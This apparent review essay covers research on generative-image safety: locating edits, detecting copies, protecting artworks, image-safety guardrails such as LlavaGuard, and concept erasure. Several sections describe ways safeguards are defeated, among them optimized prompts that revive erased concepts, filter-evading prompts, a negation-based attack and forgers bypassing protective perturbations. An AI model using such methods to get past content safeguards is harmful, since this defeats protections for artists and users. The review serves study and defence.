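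Many deceptive pictures are real photographs with one part changed, so labelling the whole image real or fake is too coarse. *DETER* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset for locating the changed part. It has 300,000 edited images, made from 38,996 real ones with four generators. Some have a whole face swapped, some have a single feature altered, such as the eyes or lips, and others have a missing patch filled in by a generator (inpainting). Earlier datasets mostly changed faces in the same places, so a detector could score well by learning to flag faces. The inpainted patches in *DETER* vary more in shape and position.

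People shown an edited image with three candidate regions picked the right one 30.3% of the time, about what guessing would give. Six standard object-detection and segmentation models found most of the edited regions, but also raised many false alarms. When the researchers trained the models only on edited images, fewer than a third of their flags for face swaps or inpainting were correct, because such training teaches a model to find an edit in every picture. Adding 140,000 unedited pictures helped considerably. For face swaps, the share of correct flags from the best model, YOLOX, rose from 29% to 78%.

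Inpainting was harder to locate than altered features, even though the inpainted areas were on average nearly four times as large. It was also more useful for training. On altered features, 47% of the flags from a model trained on inpainting were correct, close to the 50% for a model trained on altered features. When the model trained on altered features was tested on inpainting, only 7% of its flags were correct.

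Tsai and colleagues, in another workshop paper, tested whether detectors of AI-generated images hold up against deliberate evasion.

Later researchers have built larger and more realistic tests. *GIM*, published by Chen, Huang and colleagues in 2025, is a benchmark for locating AI edits, with on the order of a million images. The papers at a CVPR 2026 workshop, listed in CVF's *Authenticity & Provenance in the age of Generative AI* (2026), include *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, and a paper on calibrating detectors for images found online. Such images are a fairer test than ones researchers generate themselves, because a fake has usually been resized and compressed several times before it reaches a fact-checker.

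### Spotting near-copies of training images

In *Detecting Generative Parroting through Overfitting Masked Autoencoders*, Asgari Taghanaki and Lambourne (2024) try to detect parroting, or near-copying, with a single network, because comparing every new picture with billions of training images would be slow. They use a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They train it for so long that it practically memorizes the training set, which developers normally try to avoid. If the network then reconstructs a new picture with an error no higher than its average on the training set, the system flags the picture as a copy.

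The tests covered only technical drawings, using 535,358 sketches from computer-aided design. The copies were made by changing the lengths and angles in each sketch by a small or a larger amount. At the preferred setting, which hides 85% of the image, the system flagged 66.3% of the slightly altered copies and 62.1% of the more altered ones. It also flagged 52.5% of completely new sketches, so a flag is weak evidence of copying.

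At the preferred setting, Asgari Taghanaki and Lambourne's autoencoder did worse than the coarsest version of an older method, though they write that theirs is better. The older method reduces each sketch to a code describing how its lines connect. Its coarsest version caught 76.6% and 75.0% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 46.5% of new sketches, all better results than the autoencoder's. The autoencoder caught more copies only with half of the image hidden, and then it wrongly flagged 76% of new sketches. Asgari Taghanaki and Lambourne fairly object that the altered copies keep the connections of the originals, which suits the older method, while a real generator would often change them. The experiment couldn't test this because it included no output from a real generator.

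### Protecting artworks from imitation

All of these methods come into play after someone has made a picture. My Art My Choice is meant for artists to use before they post their work. Rhodes, Bhagat and colleagues (2023), in *My Art My Choice*, train a network to add an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make an image generator fail on the picture. The training has four aims:

- The protected picture should look like the original.
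- What the generator makes from it should have different content.
- The output should also have a different style.
- The output should resemble random noise.

As written, the preprint's formulas would reward outputs that keep the content and style, apparently because of a doubled minus sign, but the text makes clear that the opposite is intended.

The first aim conflicts with the others because a stronger perturbation protects better but is easier to see. Rhodes and colleagues offer versions of the network with different strengths so that artists can choose. The protected picture looked like the original at the 50% setting but not at 90%. Even at 50%, the generator's output was very different from its output for the unprotected picture.

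Rhodes and colleagues measured the effect with structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. For paintings from WikiArt, the original and protected versions scored 0.87 against each other, but the images generated from them scored only 0.26. The effect was much weaker on faces, where the generated images scored 0.73. This matters because they also propose the tool as a defence against deepfakes.

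The scores don't measure whether a person would still recognize the artist's style in the output. The main experiments also fed one picture at a time into a fixed generator. Someone who wants to copy a style is more likely to fine-tune a generator (train it further) on a set of the artist's works.

Rhodes and colleagues assume an opponent who is unaware of the protection, but a tool that many artists use will not stay unknown for long. The assumption matters because, in their own tests, heavy blurring weakened the protection and made the outputs more alike.

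The same month as the workshop, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, tested what happens when the opponent knows about the protection. They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not My Art My Choice, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated new ones from ten prompts. Paid online workers then compared the generated pictures with imitations from a model trained on the unprotected originals, judging quality and style separately.

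Hönig and colleagues concluded that a forger could bypass all three tools with little effort or skill. They also found that Glaze's protection depended on details of the forger's training set-up, which an artist can't control. The judges were not artists, which is a weakness because artists might notice failures of style that the judges missed. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' limits. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary viewers are also potential buyers, so an artist can already lose work to an imitation that satisfies them.

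They also argue more generally that the artist has to act first, choosing a protection before posting the picture, and can't change it in copies that others have downloaded. A forger can keep those copies, wait for better methods and try several. A perturbation would therefore have to work against every future technique, including ones designed to defeat it. The same argument applies to My Art My Choice as much as to the tools in the study.

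The researchers told the tools' developers about their results before publication. According to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the paper. The update may help with pictures that artists post from then on, but it doesn't protect those already online under an older version. A forger can also adapt again.

Work on such protection has continued nonetheless. The 2026 workshop listed by CVF included *StyleProtect*, on safeguarding artists' styles from fine-tuned generators. *Beyond Memorization*, from the same workshop, addresses copyright in the training of the generator itself. This approach and concept erasure, which removes a style from a trained model, both depend on the developer to act, and neither stops a forger from fine-tuning an open model on pictures found online.

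### Marking rules in late 2026

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires clear labels on AI-generated content in key cases, including deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code, published on 10 June, is voluntary. Independent experts drew it up as a set of practical steps for complying with Article 50 of the Act, as Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Telling viewers that a picture is AI-made is a more modest goal than WOUAF's, which is to find the person who made it. Even so, labelling can be hard to get right in practice. Two papers at the 2026 workshop took up pictures whose provenance record and watermark contradict each other, and cameras that themselves use generative AI.

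## Preventing harmful output

A developer can try to prevent harmful pictures in three ways. A separate safeguard model can check each picture after it is generated, but anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can skip the check. Editing the generator's weights can remove its ability to draw something, but may make unrelated pictures worse. The developer can also list in the prompt what to leave out, which takes little effort but works only if the generator handles such instructions correctly.

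### LlavaGuard at the workshop

An ordinary image filter has its rules built in. If it blocks nudity, it may also block the pictures in an anatomy course, and changing that means retraining it. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich et al., 2024) fine-tunes a vision-language model to check each image against a written policy, so users can change the rules by editing the policy.

The default policy has nine categories: hate, humiliation or harassment; violence, harm or cruelty; sexual content; nudity; criminal planning; illegal weapons or substance abuse; self-harm; animal cruelty; and disasters or emergencies. For each, it lists what an image should not show and what it can show. For example, weapons in a legal and safe setting are acceptable, but illegal weapons displayed to promote violence are not. The model returns a rating ("Review Needed" or "Compliant"), a category and a short explanation.

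Helff and colleagues assigned ratings and categories to about 3,200 images by hand. They started from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a research collection with plenty of violence and hate but almost no sexual content, and filled the gaps with images from web searches. A model wrote the explanations, and nobody corrected them.

The test used 345 other images and compared LlavaGuard with untuned versions of Llava, the VLM it is built on. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe images flagged and the share of acceptable images passed. In the main test, the models gave their rating before their explanation, and the supplement to *LlavaGuard* (2024) repeats the test with the order reversed.

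| Model | Rating first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Llava-1.5-7B, untuned | 64.4% | 62.3% |
| Llava-1.5-13B, untuned | 56.4% | 79.5% |
| Llava-1.6-34B, untuned | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 83.2% | 75.8% |
| LlavaGuard-13B | 86.1% | 88.5% |

Helff and colleagues emphasize that LlavaGuard-7B beats an untuned 34B model, nearly five times its size, though only by about one percentage point. The percentages imply that the untuned model caught one more unsafe image, 64 of 74 against 63. When the models explain first, the untuned 34B model beats LlavaGuard-7B by ten points. LlavaGuard-13B leads whether or not the explanation comes first, so the training does help, but its advantage over the untuned 13B model shrinks from 30 points to 9 when both explain first.

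When the rating came first, LlavaGuard-13B caught 92% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged about one acceptable image in five. Helff and colleagues argue that missing an unsafe image may be more dangerous than a false alarm. That is reasonable if a person reviews the flagged images, but on a site where nearly all images are harmless, most of the images that person reviews would be false alarms.

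### Following a changed policy

The workshop paper offered LlavaGuard for customized policies but reported no scores for changed ones. A longer preprint, *LlavaGuard* (2024), added two kinds of training example for this purpose:

- The developers take an unsafe image, such as one of drug use, and add a statement to the policy that its category is now allowed. The correct rating changes from unsafe to safe.
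- They take an image and allow up to three other categories, leaving any rule it breaks in force. An unsafe image therefore stays unsafe.

The second kind matters because a model trained only on the first could learn to pass any image whose policy contains an exception.

The final version of *LlavaGuard* appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It has 5,466 samples, 2,224 of them with altered policies, and models of 0.5B and 7B (half a billion and seven billion parameters). It also introduces the policy exception score (PES), the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy A and the share E of rule-change cases that the model judges correctly:

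PES = 2AE / (A + E).

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 that gets only 0.1 of the rule changes right has a PES of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.45.

On the 2025 test set, *LlavaGuard* reports a balanced accuracy of 90.8% and a PES of 89.9 for the 7B model, and 88.7% and 87.1 for the 0.5B model. The untuned 7B model had an accuracy of 60.8%. ImageGuard, a rival safeguard, reached 71.0% with LlavaGuard's policies, but its PES of 27.0 implies that it handled about one in six rule changes correctly.

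A model can get a high PES while missing every unsafe image. Every rule-change case turns an unsafe image into a safe one, so a model that calls everything safe gets all of these cases right and has a PES of 67, even though its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Llama Guard 3 came close to this in the paper's results, catching 0.56% of the unsafe images but still getting a PES of 66.9, far above ImageGuard's. A high PES therefore means little without the share of unsafe images caught, which was 91.4% for LlavaGuard-7B.

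The developers also tried LlavaGuard on images without human labels. In the preprint, it flagged 16,640 of the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a standard training set, and about 10% of more than 10,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from prompts designed to evade filters. For the 2025 version, they also ran untuned Llava on ImageNet. It flagged slightly more images than LlavaGuard, but only 22% of those that LlavaGuard had flagged. The paper's few chosen examples favour LlavaGuard but can't show how many of its roughly 20,000 flags were correct.

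### Newer safeguards

Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took about 60 unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled all the images under five policies, which ranged from allowing everything to forbidding even a kiss. The score is mostly F1, which combines the share of unsafe images a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

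LlavaGuard-7B scored 44.2 on average, below the 48.7 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM with no safeguard training. Both models still flagged half the images under the policy that allowed everything. Some of these policies are deliberately strange and the test is small, so the gap between the two may not mean much. But both scores are far below the 90% on LlavaGuard's own test.

Piao and colleagues also tested QwenGuard-7B, a Qwen-based safeguard trained on LlavaGuard's data. It scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's benchmark, against 57.1 for untuned Qwen, but only 32.8 on the new benchmark. The training also damaged its other abilities. For example, it answered a multiple-choice question about the number of incoming cars with a safety report on the street. Piao and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on the same data, rewarding correct ratings rather than training the model to copy whole answers.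 This preserved the model's general abilities and raised its score on the new benchmark to 45.6, still below untuned Qwen. Training on edited pairs of images raised the score to 49.4.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) closed the loophole in PES. Its Policy Shift Score tests a model on the same image under two policies, one that allows the image and one that forbids it. The model gets credit only if it is right under both, so a model that labels every image "safe" scores zero.

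| Model | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| QwenGuard-7B | 9.6 | 0.2 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 | 0.2 s |

Song and colleagues trained their model on matched pairs like those in the test, which gives it an advantage, though it still scored 70.4 on policies it was not trained on. The general models in the table are no longer the newest. The correct answers also depend partly on AI models. Three VLMs described each image, and fixed rules turned their majority description into a rating. People who judged the cases without seeing those ratings agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

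Some of LlavaGuard's weakness may come from its dataset, which Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) criticize in *SafeVision* for being small and using a single style of question and answer. They generated six question-answer pairs per image for their own safeguard, which reached 92.0% accuracy on their own dataset, 8.6 points above GPT-4o. By August 2026, there were also safeguards for more than still images. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) includes one for video and another for several kinds of media.

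### Erasing a concept from the weights

Most erasure methods train a generator to respond differently to a concept's name, so "Van Gogh" no longer produces a Van Gogh, but other inputs may. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) searched for such inputs to a version of Stable Diffusion from which Van Gogh had been erased with the early method David Bau co-authored. They optimized made-up words, each a list of numbers fed into the text encoder in place of a real word's, and found that many still produced Van Gogh pictures even though their numbers were far from those for the artist's name.

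Their own method uses no name at all. They fine-tune the generator on pictures of the unwanted concept with an empty caption, which makes it draw the concept more readily. The change in the weights is the task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_original.

They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_erased = θ_original − ατ,

where α sets the strength of the edit.

To test the idea thoroughly, they trained a model small enough to search. It draws handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers, and they tried to erase the digit 0. With five possible values for each number, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, prompts. Some of these made the conventionally erased model very likely to draw a 0. The task-vector edit kept the probability lower at every level of detail they searched.

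Stable Diffusion has too many possible prompts to search this way, so Pham and colleagues collected 100 varied inputs that produce the concept in the original model and used them to choose α. They scored the edited model by its worst case, the highest CLIP similarity between any resulting picture and the concept's name. At a low α, the concept's name no longer produced the concept, but an attack with an optimized input still could. At a higher α, this attack failed. A published attack prompt for Van Gogh, which got past seven other erasure methods, also failed.

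A high α can also damage unrelated pictures. Leaving some layers unedited reduced the damage, but the best choice of layers depended on the concept. Pham and colleagues measured the damage on only six other subjects, including Picasso, a garbage truck and Brad Pitt, so they could have missed harm to anything else. They also warn that erasing many concepts at once may seriously degrade the model. CLIP scored both the erasure and the damage, so its errors could affect the results.

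In *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested concept-erased models with attack prompts and other methods, such as supplying part of a picture or altering the denoising process. Their results suggest that attack prompts alone are too narrow a test, because a model can resist them and still be able to produce the concept. Erasure makes a model safer for ordinary users, but a determined attacker with access to its weights can try many methods besides prompts.

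### Locating knowledge before editing it

A task vector changes much of the network, so a more precise edit might do less damage. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with a workshop paper on the same subject, describes how to find where to make such an edit. Earlier work had traced much of the knowledge in early versions of Stable Diffusion to the first layer of the text encoder, while in the image network it seemed to be spread throughout.

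Their method has two steps:

1. LocoGen changes what selected cross-attention layers receive. These are the layers where the image network takes in the encoded prompt. If changing a few of them removes a style from the picture, those layers control it.
2. LocoEdit changes the weights of only those layers. It calculates the new weights directly with a formula, so it needs no lengthy training.

Basu and colleagues report that a small fraction of a model's layers controls attributes such as styles, objects and facts, and that editing them works across popular open models, including Stable Diffusion XL. They present both successes and failures, so finding the layers doesn't guarantee a good edit. Changing fewer layers should do less damage elsewhere, but a local edit can still affect related subjects that use the same weights. Because the edit starts from particular wording, it may also be vulnerable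 to the kind of unexpected input that Pham and colleagues found.

### Asking a model to leave something out

In *Do Not Think About Pink Elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 often drew an object even when prompted to leave it out, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They traced the problem to how the models represent prompts. The word "elephant" strongly affects the encoded prompt, and putting "no" in front of it does too little to cancel that effect.

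This is also a safety problem, because a user can ask for a picture *without* something forbidden and get it anyway. Hwang and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. As a defence, they added wording to the prompt based on cognitive therapy techniques, which reduced the attacks by up to 48.22%.

Stable Diffusion users have a better option, the negative prompt, a separate box for unwanted content. At each denoising step, the program runs the network once with the wanted prompt and once with the unwanted one, and combines the two noise estimates:

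ε = ε_unwanted + s(ε_wanted − ε_unwanted).

When s is above 1, this pushes the picture away from the unwanted content. The formula does the subtraction, so the network never has to interpret the word "no". It is a weak safety measure, though, because anyone who controls the program can empty the box.

Newer generators have improved on the original problem. In *No Elephants* (2025), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School asked for a room with no elephants in it. An older system, in which a chatbot passes the request to a separate image generator, drew elephants. GPT-4o, which generates the image itself, left them out. One example can't establish how often current models still fail, especially with longer prompts, but it does show that not all image generators fail this way.

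### Medical products and groups of agents

Generative models can learn from their training data to recommend a medical product for a use that no regulator has approved. Doctors may sometimes have good reason to prescribe products for such "off-label" uses, but the law in the United States and elsewhere restricts companies from promoting them. *Guardrails for Avoiding Harmful Medical Product Recommendations* (2024), a workshop paper by Daniel Lopez-Martinez of Amazon, proposes a way to identify potentially harmful recommendations and demonstrates it on a multimodal language model. Any such check has to keep up with approvals, which change over time and differ between countries.

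*The Wolf Within*, also on the programme, studied how harmful content can spread between multimodal AI agents that communicate with each other.
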